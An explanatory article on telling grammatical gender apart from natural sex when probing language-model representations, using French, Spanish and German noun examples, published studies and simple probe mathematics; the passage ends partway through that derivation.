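# Telling grammatical gender from natural sex in probes of language models

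## What grammatical gender is, and what a probe measures

Grammatical gender is a division of a language's nouns into classes. French and Spanish have two, masculine and feminine, and German adds a neuter. Most nouns for men are masculine and most nouns for women are feminine, but both classes also include thousands of nouns for things that have no sex, such as tables and ideas.

Language models represent words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers they compute as they process a text. Researchers use probes to find out what these vectors contain. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property of a word from its vector, while the model stays fixed.

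Researchers often probe for "gender", which has more than one meaning in a language like French. A probe may separate "la mère" (the mother) from "le père" (the father) because mothers are female, because "mère" is in the class of nouns that take "la", as "table" is, or because of some mixture of the two. The difference matters because a model has to track noun classes to write correct French, whereas a tendency to link nursing with women is a bias that researchers want to detect and perhaps remove.

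### Gender as agreement

The usual definition of grammatical gender comes from the linguist Greville Corbett, whose 1991 book *Gender* is the standard reference. His later survey chapter, *Number of Genders*, defines gender by agreement, the change in form of other words to match a noun. A language has gender only if different nouns require different agreeing forms. French has gender by this definition. In "une petite table blanche" (a small white table), an example from *The gender-marking effect in spoken word recognition* (Grosjean, Dommergues and colleagues, 1994), the article and both adjectives take feminine forms because "table" is feminine. If "livre" (book) replaces "table", all three change, giving "un petit livre blanc".

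The evidence for a noun's gender therefore lies in the words that agree with it. Many Russian nouns ending in -a are feminine, but "papa" (daddy) takes masculine agreement, so it is masculine. A language can also have separate words for males and females without having gender. Kanuri, spoken in Nigeria, has "tádà" for a boy and "férò" for a girl, but no other word changes to match them, so Corbett classes it as a language without gender. Such languages make up a little over half of the 250-odd languages in the survey.

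Agreement can also work at a distance. In "Construite au début du siècle, cette table est un chef-d'œuvre" (Built at the turn of the century, this table is a masterpiece), the first word is feminine to agree with "table", which comes well after it. French listeners use such early cues. Grosjean and colleagues played people 24 nouns in fragments that grew by 60 milliseconds at a time. Listeners needed on average 51 per cent of the noun to identify it when "un" or "une" came earlier in the phrase, and 60 per cent without the article. The training text of a language model contains the same cues, and keeping track of them would help a model that learns by predicting words.

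Linguists call the way nouns are sorted into classes gender assignment. Corbett, in *Systems of Gender Assignment*, finds two kinds of system. In 53 of the sampled languages, meaning determines the class of all or most nouns. Kannada, in southern India, makes nouns for men masculine and nouns for women feminine, and puts nearly everything else, including dogs and infants, in the neuter. In 59 other languages, meaning determines the class of nouns for males and females, and form, which can be sound or inflection, determines much of the remainder. In Qafar, a language of Ethiopia and Djibouti, a noun not covered by the meaning rules is feminine if it ends in an accented vowel and otherwise masculine. In Russian, the set of case endings a noun takes usually indicates its gender.

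Corbett found no language that assigns gender by form alone, and where form and meaning conflict, meaning normally determines the gender. For example, Qafar "abbà" (father) is masculine even though it ends in an accented vowel, like a feminine noun. Rules predict the gender of at least 85 per cent of nouns in every language that linguists have carefully studied, which is more than most learners would guess. Speakers have to learn the rest as a convention. But many of the rules have nothing to do with meaning. Russian, for example, has two words for a car, the masculine "avtomobil'" and the feminine "mašina".

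Meaning takes precedence in assigning grammatical gender, which makes it hard for probes to tell gender from sex. Researchers who want to study sex naturally pick nouns for people, and the grammar ties the gender of those nouns to sex.

French uses both meaning and form to assign gender. Lyster (2006), in *Predictability in French gender attribution*, tested how well endings predict the gender of 9,961 nouns from a children's dictionary, and counted an ending as reliable if at least 90 per cent of the nouns that share it have the same gender. He found that 81 per cent of feminine nouns and 80 per cent of masculine nouns have a reliable ending that correctly predicts their gender. These figures are slightly high because Lyster left out nouns whose ending occurs only once in the dictionary, including common words such as "la jambe" (leg) and "le doigt" (finger). They also depend on spelling.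 Only six final sounds are reliable on their own, and they cover 18 per cent of the nouns.

### Five properties that share one name

Linguists have long distinguished several kinds of gender. Hellinger and Bußmann, in *Gender across languages*, separate grammatical, lexical, referential and social gender. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, apply much the same division to software that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Work on probes must also distinguish a noun's grammatical gender from the ending that suggests it, which makes five properties in all.

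Grammatical gender is the class itself, which agreement reveals: "table" is feminine because French speakers say "une petite table". A formal cue is a part of the noun's spelling or sound that predicts the class, such as -ité for feminine nouns and -isme for masculine ones. The cue and the class can come apart, as in "la photo", which is feminine despite an ending that usually goes with masculine nouns. (It is short for "la photographie", as Lyster points out.)

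Lexical sex is part of a noun's definition, so a noun can have it without referring to anyone in particular. "Mother" is one example, and Cao and Daumé observe that "son" calls for "his" in "Every son loves his parents". Referent sex is the sex of the particular person or animal a noun refers to. "The doctor" has no lexical sex, but the doctor who came this morning was a man or a woman, and "she" in the next sentence may show which.

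Sex association is a looser link in meaning between a noun and one sex, one that is not part of the noun's definition. In another example from Cao and Daumé, many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will assume that the cousin is a woman, though neither noun means that. Nouns that don't name occupations can have a sex association too. "Beard" is associated with men, though a beard is not a male being.

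"Natural sex" is the general term for lexical sex, referent sex and sex association, which all concern sex as a matter of meaning or fact. Cao and Daumé prefer the term "gender" here too, with good reason, since people's pronouns need not match their anatomy or be limited to two kinds. Most studies still use only two labels, a practice that Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, describes as common in computational work on language.

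Four French nouns show how the five properties combine.

| Noun | Grammatical gender | Formal cue | Lexical sex | Referent sex | Sex association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| la table (table) | feminine | weak: 54% of nouns with the final sound /l/ are masculine | none | none | none obvious |
| la mère (mother) | feminine | weak: "père" (father) and "frère" (brother) have the same ending | female | female | already in the definition |
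| l'infirmière (female nurse) | feminine | -ière, usually feminine | female | female | female, through the occupation |
| le médecin (doctor) | masculine | -in, with similar spellings of the same sound: 98% masculine | none | that of the doctor in question | male, by stereotype |

"La table" has a class but no lexical or referent sex. In "la mère" and "l'infirmière", class, lexical sex and referent sex all match, so a list made up of such words and their male counterparts can't separate these properties. The article in "l'infirmière" doesn't show the noun's class, since "l'" stands before both masculine and feminine nouns. French speakers can use "le médecin" for a woman, in which case the noun stays masculine while the person is female.

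In English, the article "the" and the adjective "small" look the same before "table", "mother" and "doctor", and only pronouns vary. Corbett counts English as a rare language whose gender shows only in its pronouns, while Cao and Daumé follow the more common view that it has no grammatical gender, and mention that some dispute this. The disagreement makes little difference here, because on either view English speakers choose "he" or "she" for a doctor based on what they know or assume about the doctor, regardless of the noun. *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (2022) lists English endings that look like formal cues, such as -man in "policeman" and -ess in "waitress", but these mark lexical sex and do not predict a noun class.

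A probe for "gender" in an English model could therefore be detecting any of three properties, all related to sex. In French, it could also be detecting the noun's gender class or its ending. Researchers running the experiment in English would have no reason to control for either of these.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a vector for every piece of the text, typically a word or part of a word. These vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries (768 in BERT, a much-studied early model). To probe for a property of nouns, a researcher runs sentences through the model and copies each noun's vector from a chosen layer. If the model splits a noun into several pieces, the researcher averages their vectors or takes the last one.

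Such a vector is contextual, meaning that the model computes it from the text around the word. Some older methods instead give each word a static vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs. The earliest probing studies used static vectors, according to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). In a contextual vector for "médecin", the model may have mixed in information from the article "le", from an adjective, or from a woman's name two sentences back, so noun class and referent sex can both reach the vector from outside the noun. A static vector can only reflect the words that appeared near the noun across the whole training text, including all the articles and adjectives that agreed with it.

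The simplest probe, and the most common, is linear. Write h for the vector. The probe has one weight for each entry of h, which together form a vector w, and one further number c. Its prediction is

sign(w·h + c)

where w·h means: multiply each entry of h by its weight and add up the results. If the total is positive the probe answers "feminine", and if it is negative, "masculine". In geometric terms, w is a direction in the model's vector space, the probe measures how far along that direction a noun lies, and c sets the point at which the answer flips. When the labels are masculine and feminine, or male and female, researchers often call w a gender direction.

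Fitting the probe means choosing w and c using examples with known labels. Let y be +1 for a feminine noun and −1 for a masculine one. Logistic regression, a standard method, chooses the w and c that minimize the sum of log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + c))) over all training nouns, usually with a penalty on large weights. Each term is close to zero when w·h + c is large and has the correct sign, and grows when it is large and has the wrong sign. A cruder alternative is to subtract the average masculine vector from the average feminine one and use the difference as w. In both methods, the labels alone define the two classes, and what the researcher meant by them has no effect on the result.

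High accuracy on the training nouns is very weak evidence that the vectors encode gender. With vectors of 768 entries, a linear probe can perfectly separate up to 769 nouns under any labelling, even a random one, unless the vectors line up in some special way. Researchers therefore keep some examples back and report held-out accuracy, the share of these that the probe labels correctly. For a property of nouns, the held-out examples should contain different nouns, not just new sentences with the old ones. Otherwise the probe may score well by recognising a noun from training, such as "table".

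High held-out accuracy shows that the vectors contain something that correlates with the label, and that the correlation holds for new words. Whether a score is high depends on what it is compared with, a question Belinkov raises about an imagined probe that scores 87.8. For French noun class, 50 per cent would be far too low a baseline, because by Lyster's counts a rule based only on word endings would get about four nouns in five right, and some of the rest by luck. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper that uses probes to detect whether a model saw test questions during training, takes the consensus to be that accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control. The best-known controls are control tasks, which give the probe arbitrary labels to learn. Low accuracy is also weak evidence that the property is absent, since the vectors may encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot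 detect.

### Decodable and used

If the accuracy is high and the comparison fair, the property is decodable from the vectors, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. The researcher fits the probe after the model has finished training, and the probe's accuracy doesn't measure what the later layers do with the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, point out that a vector can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

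Experiments that alter the vectors partly support this. Belinkov reviews two with different results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's vectors, and the model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement, so the probe had found something the model relied on. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's vectors and found that removing an easily decoded property could make little difference to the model's predictions. A successful probe is therefore a reason to alter the vectors and test whether the model uses the property, but it is a poor substitute for that test.

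A language model needs a noun's grammatical gender to choose between "blanc" and "blanche" after it, but may need a doctor's sex to choose between "il" and "elle" in a later sentence. A probe could decode both properties from the same vector even if the model uses only one of them for a given word. Decoding one would not show how the model uses the other.

If every feminine noun in a probe's training list denotes a female and every masculine noun a male, the probe can label them all correctly by reading grammatical gender, sex, or a mix of the two. It will be equally accurate on other nouns of this kind in each case, so we can't tell from its accuracy whether it read gender, sex, or both.

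Stańczak faced a version of this problem when studying bias in Czech, Slovak and Polish models, and judged it infeasible to separate the effects of the different kinds of gender completely. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, showed that accurate probes can absorb a correlated property in practice. Klein fitted probes to tell surgeons from nurses in English biographies, using training data in which 90 per cent of the surgeons were men and 90 per cent of the nurses women. Nearly all the probes classified held-out biographies almost perfectly. Klein then had a language model rewrite biographies to change only the person's pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. In one of the two models studied, this moved the "occupation" score by 9 to 42 per cent of the average distance between surgeons and nurses, depending on the probe, even though these probes were statistically equivalent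 in accuracy.

When Klein fitted the probes to balanced data, with as many women as men in each occupation, most of the systematic shift disappeared. This was possible because there are plenty of female surgeons and male nurses to write about. Balancing grammatical gender against sex requires nouns whose grammar and meaning conflict, such as the feminine noun "la masculinité" ("masculinity").

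## Why "la masculinité" matters: nouns whose class and meaning disagree

"La masculinité" means "masculinity", but the noun is grammatically feminine. FrenchDictionary.com's example sentence for *masculinité* describes a man called Pascal who lifts heavy objects to show off "sa masculinité". "Sa" can mean "his" or "her". It is feminine here because "masculinité" is, and it would be the same if Pascal were a woman.

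"La masculinité" is feminine because of its ending. French forms many names of qualities by adding -ité to an adjective, and these names are feminine whatever the adjective means, as in "la rapidité" (speed) and "la féminité" (femininity). So the noun's class and its formal cue are both feminine. The noun has no lexical sex, because masculinity, unlike a father, is not a male being. It has no referent sex either. Cao and Daumé hold that this kind of gender exists only when there is an entity being referred to, and "sa masculinité" refers to a quality of Pascal's, which has no sex even though Pascal does. One can also speak of a woman's masculinity.

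The remaining property, sex association, is male and unusually strong. Vocabulary.com, under *virilité*, explains "masculinité" as the properties characteristic of the male sex. It is hard to define "masculinity" without mentioning men, whereas a definition of "nurse" can easily leave women out.

"La masculinité" is therefore a dissociating noun, one whose grammatical gender disagrees with its natural sex, but it separates grammatical gender only from sex association. If a probe labels it "male", the probe is responding to something other than noun class, perhaps to a link with men. The same probe might still fail to detect that the sentry in a particular sentence is a woman, because a model might represent "this word has to do with men" and "this person is a man" quite differently.

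### Four nouns that cross class with meaning

A probe might label "la masculinité" feminine because it detects grammatical gender or because it labels nearly every noun feminine, and one noun can't show which. A crossed noun set, in which every combination of grammatical gender and natural sex occurs equally often, can distinguish the two explanations. Two stems and two endings are enough to build a small set.

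| Noun | Grammatical gender | Sex association | Answer from noun class | Answer from meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| la masculinité (masculinity) | feminine | male | F | M |
| la féminité (femininity) | feminine | female | F | F |
| le masculinisme (masculinism) | masculine | male | M | M |
| le féminisme (feminism) | masculine | female | M | F |

F stands for "feminine" or "female" here, and M for "masculine" or "male".

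Suppose a researcher tests two probes on "masculinité", "féminité", "masculinisme" and "féminisme", in that order, and marks their outputs against sex association. A probe that detects noun class outputs F, F, M, M. It is right about "féminité" and "masculinisme" but wrong about the other two, so it scores 50 per cent. A probe that detects meaning outputs M, F, M, F and scores 100 per cent. If the researcher marks the outputs against grammatical gender instead, the two scores are swapped.

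A probe that guesses at random also averages 50 per cent, so the pattern of answers matters as well as the score. Four nouns are too few to rule out luck, since a guessing probe gets all four right one time in sixteen.

Real probes may well read both properties at once. Let g be +1 for a feminine noun and −1 for a masculine one, and let s be +1 for a noun associated with women and −1 for a noun associated with men. Suppose that the probe's score for a noun is

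ag + bs + c

where a is the weight of noun class, b is the weight of sex association, both are positive, and c is the same for every noun. The four scores are then:

- la masculinité: a − b + c
- la féminité: a + b + c
- le masculinisme: −a − b + c
- le féminisme: −a + b + c

For simplicity, we can set c to zero. "Féminité" then always gets a positive score and "masculinisme" a negative one, so neither noun helps us measure the mixture of a and b. The answers for "masculinité" and "féminisme" depend on which of a and b is larger. If a is even slightly larger, the probe labels "féminité" and "masculinité" feminine and "féminisme" and "masculinisme" masculine, just as it would if it read noun class alone. Accuracy on a crossed set therefore shows which signal is stronger, but not how much of the weaker one is present.

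Half the difference between the scores for "féminité" and "masculinité" equals b, and half the difference between the scores for "masculinité" and "masculinisme" equals a. The constant c cancels in both differences.

### Objections to the four nouns

In this set, both nouns beginning with "masculin-" are associated with men and both beginning with "fémin-" with women, so a probe could score 100 per cent on meaning by recognising the spelling of the stem. If a model splits "masculinité" into "masculin" and "ité", the first piece carries the sex association and the second carries the noun class. The result could then depend on which vector the researcher uses, because the vector of the last piece would probably favour noun class, while an average over the pieces would give the stem more weight.

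This objection is strongest when the probe's training list also includes words with these stems. If the probe was trained only on other nouns, such as "père" and "mère", the letters "masculin" can help it only if the model's vector for them already resembles its vectors for nouns that denote males. That resemblance would usually come from meaning.

With these stems, however, it could also be a matter of grammar, because "masculin" and "féminin" are the French names of the noun classes. The Collins dictionary entry for *masculin* includes both uses, in "Elle a une allure assez masculine" (She looks rather masculine) and in "'Hémisphère' est un nom masculin" ("Hémisphère" is a masculine noun). Dictionaries and grammar lessons put "masculin" beside thousands of masculine nouns. If a model has learned this connection, a probe that reads noun class might label "la masculinité" masculine, and a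 researcher would wrongly conclude that the probe reads meaning. Keeping the stems out of the training list does not prevent this.

The endings are also a confound. Nouns in -ité name qualities, while nouns in -isme mostly name doctrines and movements. In this set, all the feminine nouns end in -ité, and all the masculine nouns end in -isme and name movements. A probe that outputs F, F, M, M may be detecting the noun's class, its ending, or the difference between a quality and a movement.

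"Masculinisme" is also not the antonym of "féminisme", as the Office québécois de la langue française (OQLF), Quebec's official language office, points out. Depending on who uses it, "masculinisme" can mean a movement to restore traditional male roles, a movement of men who feel that they lose parental rights because of their sex, or a patriarchal attitude. It always has a somewhat pejorative tone. A probe that responds to tone, or to how common a word is, could therefore score the two nouns differently for reasons unrelated to sex.

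The four nouns are still a useful illustration, and a probe that labels them M, F, M, F is not relying on noun class alone. But we can't conclude from them what a probe detects.

### Repairs with other stems

"La virilité" (virility) solves part of the problem. It is feminine and associated with men, and its stem, unlike "masculin-", does not also name a noun class. But it still ends in -ité, and French has few masculine nouns for qualities clearly associated with women to compare it with.

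Concrete nouns work better. "La barbe" (beard) and "la prostate" are feminine nouns associated with men, and "l'utérus" and "le soutien-gorge" (bra) are masculine nouns associated with women. These nouns share no stems, so a probe can't identify them all by recognising one string of letters. A researcher can also compare nouns of the same kind by building one crossed set from body parts and another from clothes.

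| | Feminine, associated with men | Feminine, associated with women | Masculine, associated with men | Masculine, associated with women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | la prostate | la vulve | le pénis | l'utérus |
| Clothes | la cravate (tie) | la jupe (skirt) | le caleçon (boxer shorts) | le soutien-gorge (bra) |

Within each row, noun class no longer matches the distinction between qualities and movements. The endings also vary. The masculine noun "soutien-gorge" is particularly useful because its second half, "gorge" (throat or bust), is a feminine noun on its own, so a probe that relies on the end of the word should misclassify it.

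Anyone building such a list should look up each noun's gender in a dictionary, even when it seems obvious. The article in "l'utérus" doesn't show the noun's gender, and a single wrong label would spoil a set of four.

The associations also differ in kind, since prostates are linked to men by anatomy and ties by custom, and plenty of women wear ties. If a probe labelled the body nouns by meaning and the clothing nouns by class, that might be because the vectors encode the customary association more weakly. It would help to have people rate how strongly they connect each noun with men or women.

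Other languages allow similar sets. Spanish has the antonyms "la masculinidad" and "la feminidad" (Vocabulary.com), both feminine because of the ending -dad. It also has "la próstata" and "el útero", although the final -a and -o make their class very easy to tell from the spelling. German "die Männlichkeit" (masculinity) is feminine because nouns in -keit are. The German word for a beard, "der Bart", is masculine, while the French and Spanish words are feminine. Beards are associated with men in all three languages, so a probe that detects only meaning should treat the three words alike, while one that detects noun class should separate the German word from the other two.

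### What published probes have reported

No published probe appears to have reported results on nouns like "la masculinité". Xiao and Li (2026) did the closest work in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*. They looked for the direction that separates masculine from feminine nouns in the contextual vectors of four models, using 5,988 Spanish and 5,998 French nouns, half of them masculine and half feminine in each language. To keep sex out of the estimate, they removed all nouns for people and animals, including occupations and family members. Nouns such as "masculinité" and "barbe" are not in those categories.

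Xiao and Li recognised that nouns for things can have a sex association, which they call semantic contamination. They give the Spanish examples of "luna" (moon), a feminine noun that writers often link with feminine traits, and "sol" (sun), a masculine noun with masculine associations. Class and association agree in both examples, so neither noun could show which of the two a probe detects.

They measured the contamination of a noun w as

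I(w) = |cos(e(w), d)|

where e(w) is the noun's vector, d is a direction that separates male from female words, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is large when the noun lies far to either side. They then gave contaminated nouns less weight when estimating the grammatical direction. The vertical bars mean that the formula ignores the sign. A noun with a strong male association gets the same value as one with an equally strong female association, whatever its class. "La masculinité", whose association opposes its class, and "le masculinisme", whose association supports it, could therefore receive the same weight, although they would distort the estimate in opposite ways.

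The weighting brought little benefit, and Xiao and Li suggest that their measure of contamination may be the reason. They report only averages over thousands of nouns. Twenty nouns whose class and meaning disagree would make up about 0.3 per cent of the French list, too few to change an average noticeably. But Xiao and Li have published their noun lists and vectors, so other researchers could look up these nouns and check whether their vectors match their class or their meaning.

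### Nouns of fixed gender for people of either sex

To separate grammatical gender from referent sex, a researcher needs nouns that refer to people, but most of these are unsuitable because their gender follows the person's sex. Even "collègue" (colleague), which has the same form for both sexes, is masculine for a man ("un collègue") and feminine for a woman ("une collègue").

But some French nouns for people keep one gender whoever they refer to. The OQLF's *Appellations de personnes à genre grammatical fixe* lists about thirty, including the feminine "sentinelle" (sentry), "victime" (victim) and "personne" (person), and the masculine "individu" (individual) and "génie" (genius). "Le mannequin" (fashion model) is traditionally masculine too, though many models are women. Several of these nouns were once words for objects. *Troubles dans l'épicène* (da Cunha and Le Draoulec, 2026), a study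 of how the gender of such nouns is changing, traces "personne" to the Latin for a mask and "mannequin" to a word for a figurine.

These nouns have no lexical sex, and their referent sex depends on the sentence. "La victime" is a dissociating noun when the victim is a man and an ordinary one when the victim is a woman. Using one noun for both therefore gives a very clean comparison:

- Paul est la victime. (Paul is the victim.)
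- Claire est la victime. (Claire is the victim.)

Both sentences use the same noun, with the same class, ending and article, and neither contains a word that agrees with Paul or Claire. If a probe gives "victime" a different label in each, the difference can't come from the noun's class. It might still come from the name itself, so a careful test would use many names and place them some distance from the noun.

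Pairing "personne" with "individu", a masculine noun of similar meaning, produces another crossed set. Paul and Claire can each be called "une personne discrète" (a discreet person) or "un individu discret" (a discreet individual). In the order Paul as "personne", Claire as "personne", Paul as "individu", Claire as "individu", a probe that detects noun class outputs F, F, M, M, and one that detects referent sex outputs M, F, M, F. These are the same patterns as for "la masculinité" and its three companions, but here they concern a person's sex.

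This comparison works only with contextual vectors, since a static vector for "victime" is the same in both sentences. Many language models compute a word's vector only from the text up to that word, so "Paul" must come before "victime" to affect its vector.

French speakers don't always use a noun's dictionary gender. Da Cunha and Le Draoulec had 35 native speakers from France choose between "un" and "une" before 60 of these nouns, in sentences where the person's sex conflicted with the noun's usual gender. For instance, a sentence about a woman who had arrived continued with "C'était un/une pirate" (It was a pirate). Speakers chose the other gender in 16 per cent of their answers overall and in nearly 25 per cent for masculine nouns, which implies only a few per cent for feminine ones. About 74 per cent of the masculine nouns and 48 per cent of the feminine nouns received the other gender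 at least once.

Similar forms occur in print. Da Cunha and Le Draoulec quote "une témoin" (a female witness) from the newspaper *Libération* and "le ou la victime" from an official legal glossary, although "témoin" is traditionally masculine and "victime" feminine. Usage also varies by region. The two linguists treat "médecin" (doctor) as a noun with one gender, while the OQLF gives both "un médecin" and "une médecin".

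This variation is a problem for probes because a model learns from what people write. If its training text often has "une témoin" for women, the class of "témoin" follows the person's sex, as it does for "collègue". Feminine nouns are safer, especially those with an ending that fixes the gender. Da Cunha and Le Draoulec suggest that the suffixes -té and -ette do this, as in "la célébrité" (celebrity) and "la vedette" (star), both of which can refer to a man.

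Spanish has close equivalents. "La persona" and "la víctima" are feminine, and "el miembro" (member) and "el individuo" are masculine, whoever they refer to. Many animal names also keep one gender for both sexes, so a male frog is the feminine "la rana macho".

Such words can distort a measurement even when no probe is involved. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias in Gendered Language Corpora* (2024) describes a method that uses a language model to find the words for people in Spanish texts and count the masculine and feminine ones. Nouns of fixed gender made up 5.8 per cent of the words for people. The method counted them by their grammatical gender, adding 258 to the feminine total and 92 to the masculine. The plural "personas" accounted for 149 of the feminine ones. None of these words reveals anyone's sex, so a text that often uses "personas" will seem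 to mention more women than it does.

### "Das Mädchen" and mixed agreement

The German noun "das Mädchen" (girl) is neuter because all nouns formed with the diminutive suffix -chen are neuter. Unlike "la victime", it has a lexical sex, since a Mädchen is female by definition. Its grammatical gender therefore differs from its lexical sex.

The neuter noun "Mädchen" (girl) is an imperfect test for separating class from sex when the probe was trained only on masculine and feminine nouns. Such a probe has no correct label for a neuter noun, even if it detects only class. If it labels "Mädchen" feminine, it may be detecting sex, or neuter nouns may happen to fall on the feminine side of its dividing line. Other nouns in -chen can help check this. "Söhnchen" (little son) and "Töchterchen" (little daughter) are both neuter and have the same ending, so a probe that consistently separates such pairs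 must be using something other than class or ending.

Some Irish nouns have the grammatical gender opposite to the sex they refer to. "Cailín" (girl) is masculine, like other nouns in -ín, and "stail" (stallion) is feminine. Few such words exist in any language, because meaning usually determines a noun's gender when meaning and form conflict.

In German, a noun's meaning can override its grammatical gender in a pronoun, but not in an article or adjective. *Genus und Sexus im Konflikt* (Hübner, 2021) gives the example "Ein nettes Mädchen steht an der Ampel" (A nice girl is standing at the traffic light), where the article and adjective have to be neuter. The next sentence can begin with the neuter "es" or the feminine "sie", so "Es isst ein Eis" and "Sie isst ein Eis" (She is eating an ice cream) are both correct. Linguists call a noun that allows this choice a hybrid noun, and they call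 the combination of neuter and feminine forms for one noun mixed agreement.

The choice follows a general pattern, which Corbett (2022), in *The Agreement Hierarchy revisited*, sets out as a scale of four positions:

attributive > predicate > relative pronoun > personal pronoun

Attributive words are those inside the noun phrase, such as articles and adjectives. Under Corbett's rule, the share of agreement based on meaning never falls as one moves right along the scale. The rule describes proportions in a large body of text, so individual sentences can depart from it. English has a similar pattern with number. People say "this family", never "these family", but they do say "my family are coming" and then call the family "they". In a study of 26 such nouns in spoken American English, cited by Corbett, verbs were plural 9 per cent of the time and personal pronouns 94 per cent.

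Hübner tested relative pronouns, which are in the middle of the scale, by having students in Berlin complete sentences in which the pronoun came four words after "Mädchen". Among the 138 students whose answers varied, 34 per cent of the pronouns were feminine. With the same grammar and in neutral contexts, the share was 19 per cent for a small child and 35 per cent for an older girl. In two small pilot studies with personal pronouns, participants chose "sie" almost every time. In *The effects of modality on gender agreement conflicts in German*, Hübner found that 88 per cent of 1,628 cases from a collection of informal web texts followed the girl's sex. Neuter forms occurred mainly in relative pronouns and close to the noun.

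In German training text, "Mädchen" therefore appears with neuter articles and adjectives just before it and, more often than not, feminine pronouns further on. A model's vector for the noun may reflect both. If a probe detects a feminine feature in that vector, the feature could come from the meaning "female" or from how often "sie" follows "Mädchen", and we can't tell which from this noun alone. Hübner's results for age complicate this further, because they mean the choice of "sie" depends on more than sex.

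A model's choice of pronouns can show the conflict between a noun's class and its meaning. *GRUFF* (2026), a test of how language models use German pronouns, found near-perfect agreement with masculine and feminine nouns, even when no earlier sentence had supplied the pronoun. "Mädchen" would be a more revealing case, since "es" and "sie" are both correct. A model that has learned the human pattern should use neuter forms close to the noun and switch to "sie" later, which requires both the noun's class and the girl's sex.

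## How a probe trained on sex comes to read noun class

Storing noun class helps a language model predict French text, so a researcher who looks for sex in the model's vectors will also find noun class there.

### Why models store noun class

Suppose a model has read "chaque table est" (each table is) and the next word is a form of "white". "Chaque" looks the same before nouns of both classes, so the choice between "blanc" and "blanche" depends on "table". A model with no information about the class of "table" can do no better than give both forms equal probability, which adds one bit to its prediction error on the usual measure. A model that has stored the class avoids this error. Storing the class helps in the same way wherever an adjective, participle or pronoun agrees with a noun, whether the noun denotes a person or a thing, while information about someone's sex helps only in text about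 people.

Large language models learn gender agreement. In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities models gave to paired sentences, one correct and one incorrect, that differ in a single word form. The two best large models, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, gave the sentence with the correct gender the higher probability in about 91 per cent of pairs, averaged over languages, some of which have little training text. A model could get some of the pairs about people right by using the person's sex, but it could not do this for pairs about things.

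A noun's static vector can hold its class. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, trained two small models on French Wikipedia and then invented nouns by averaging the vectors of two real ones, such as the feminine "bague" (ring) and the masculine "bracelet". They showed the model a single sentence in which the new noun followed "le" or "la", and updated only its word vectors. One of the models then chose the right form of an adjective 96.5 per cent of the time for masculine nouns and 82.4 per cent for feminine ones, although it had never seen the noun with an adjective. Since only the word vectors had changed, the rest of the network could already turn a noun's class into agreement. In the other model, the update also changed the vector of "le", so class may also be spread over related words.

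### An early experiment with artificial French

Conti and Wisniewski (2023), in *Using Artificial French Data to Understand the Emergence of Gender Bias*, tested whether agreement alone is enough to produce a class signal. They wrote small grammars that generate French-like sentences at random. The sentences had no coherent meaning, and the models received each word as a single unit, without its spelling, so the models could not use sex or word endings to infer a noun's class.

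Some nouns always appeared with words that show their class, such as "une", and others only with words that don't, such as "chaque". Conti and Wisniewski trained 20 models, each on 10,000 sentences, and fitted a probe for gender to each model's final layer. They tested the probes on nouns that the probes had not seen in training, with these average accuracies:

| Noun's context when the model was learning | Tested where context hides class | Tested where context shows class |
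|---|---|---|
| Class always hidden | 50.37% | 95.84% |
| Class always shown | 99.26% | 99.99% |

When the model hasn't learned a noun's class and the test sentence gives no clue to it, the probe does no better than chance. The 99.26 per cent score comes from what the model had already learned, since those test sentences gave no clue. The 95.84 per cent score comes from clues in the test sentences, since the model had no chance to learn the class of those nouns beforehand. The noun class in a contextual vector can therefore come from either source, and a high score doesn't show which one the probe relied on.

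Conti and Wisniewski also included nouns like "artiste", which can be masculine or feminine. When the context showed a gender, the probe's label matched it almost every time. When the context did not, the probe gave the label feminine 60.93 per cent of the time to nouns that had been feminine in 75 per cent of their gendered training contexts. The artificial sentences did not refer to anyone, so the probe can only have detected agreement, although the paper describes it as identifying the gender of the noun's referent.

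These models had three layers, which was tiny even for 2023, and the percentages don't carry over to present systems. For nouns whose class the model had never seen, some models leaned towards masculine and others towards feminine, even when their training text was balanced, so a result from one model could be an accident of its training.

### How the two signals mix

A simple model of a noun's vector shows how a probe trained on sex picks up class. Let

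h = g·a + s·b + noise

As in the example with four nouns, g is +1 for feminine nouns, s is +1 for nouns on the female side in meaning, and both are otherwise −1. Here, though, a and b are vectors, where a is the contribution of noun class to h and b is that of sex. Agreement produces the noun-class term even for nouns without sex. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, found that nouns for things lie closer together in real word vectors when they share a gender.

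Assume that half the training nouns are grammatically feminine and half (not necessarily the same half) are female, that a and b are at right angles, and that the noise averages out. The correlation r between g and s then equals the share of nouns whose class and sex agree minus the share for which they disagree. So r = 0.95 means 97.5 per cent agree and 2.5 per cent are dissociating nouns.

The simplest probe uses the difference between the two average vectors. Among the female nouns s is always +1 and g averages r, so their mean vector is b + r·a. The mean vector of the male nouns is −b − r·a. Subtracting gives the probe's direction:

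w = 2b + 2r·a

The researcher labelled the nouns only by sex, but the direction contains noun class in proportion to r.

The probe scores a noun by w·h, and a positive score means "female". Multiplying the score by s makes a positive number mean "correct" for both sexes. Leaving out the noise, the results are:

- class and sex agree: 2|b|² + 2r|a|²
- class and sex disagree: 2|b|² − 2r|a|²

Here |a|² is the squared length of a, which measures the strength of the class signal, and |b|² does the same for sex. The probe labels a dissociating noun correctly only if

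r < |b|²/|a|²

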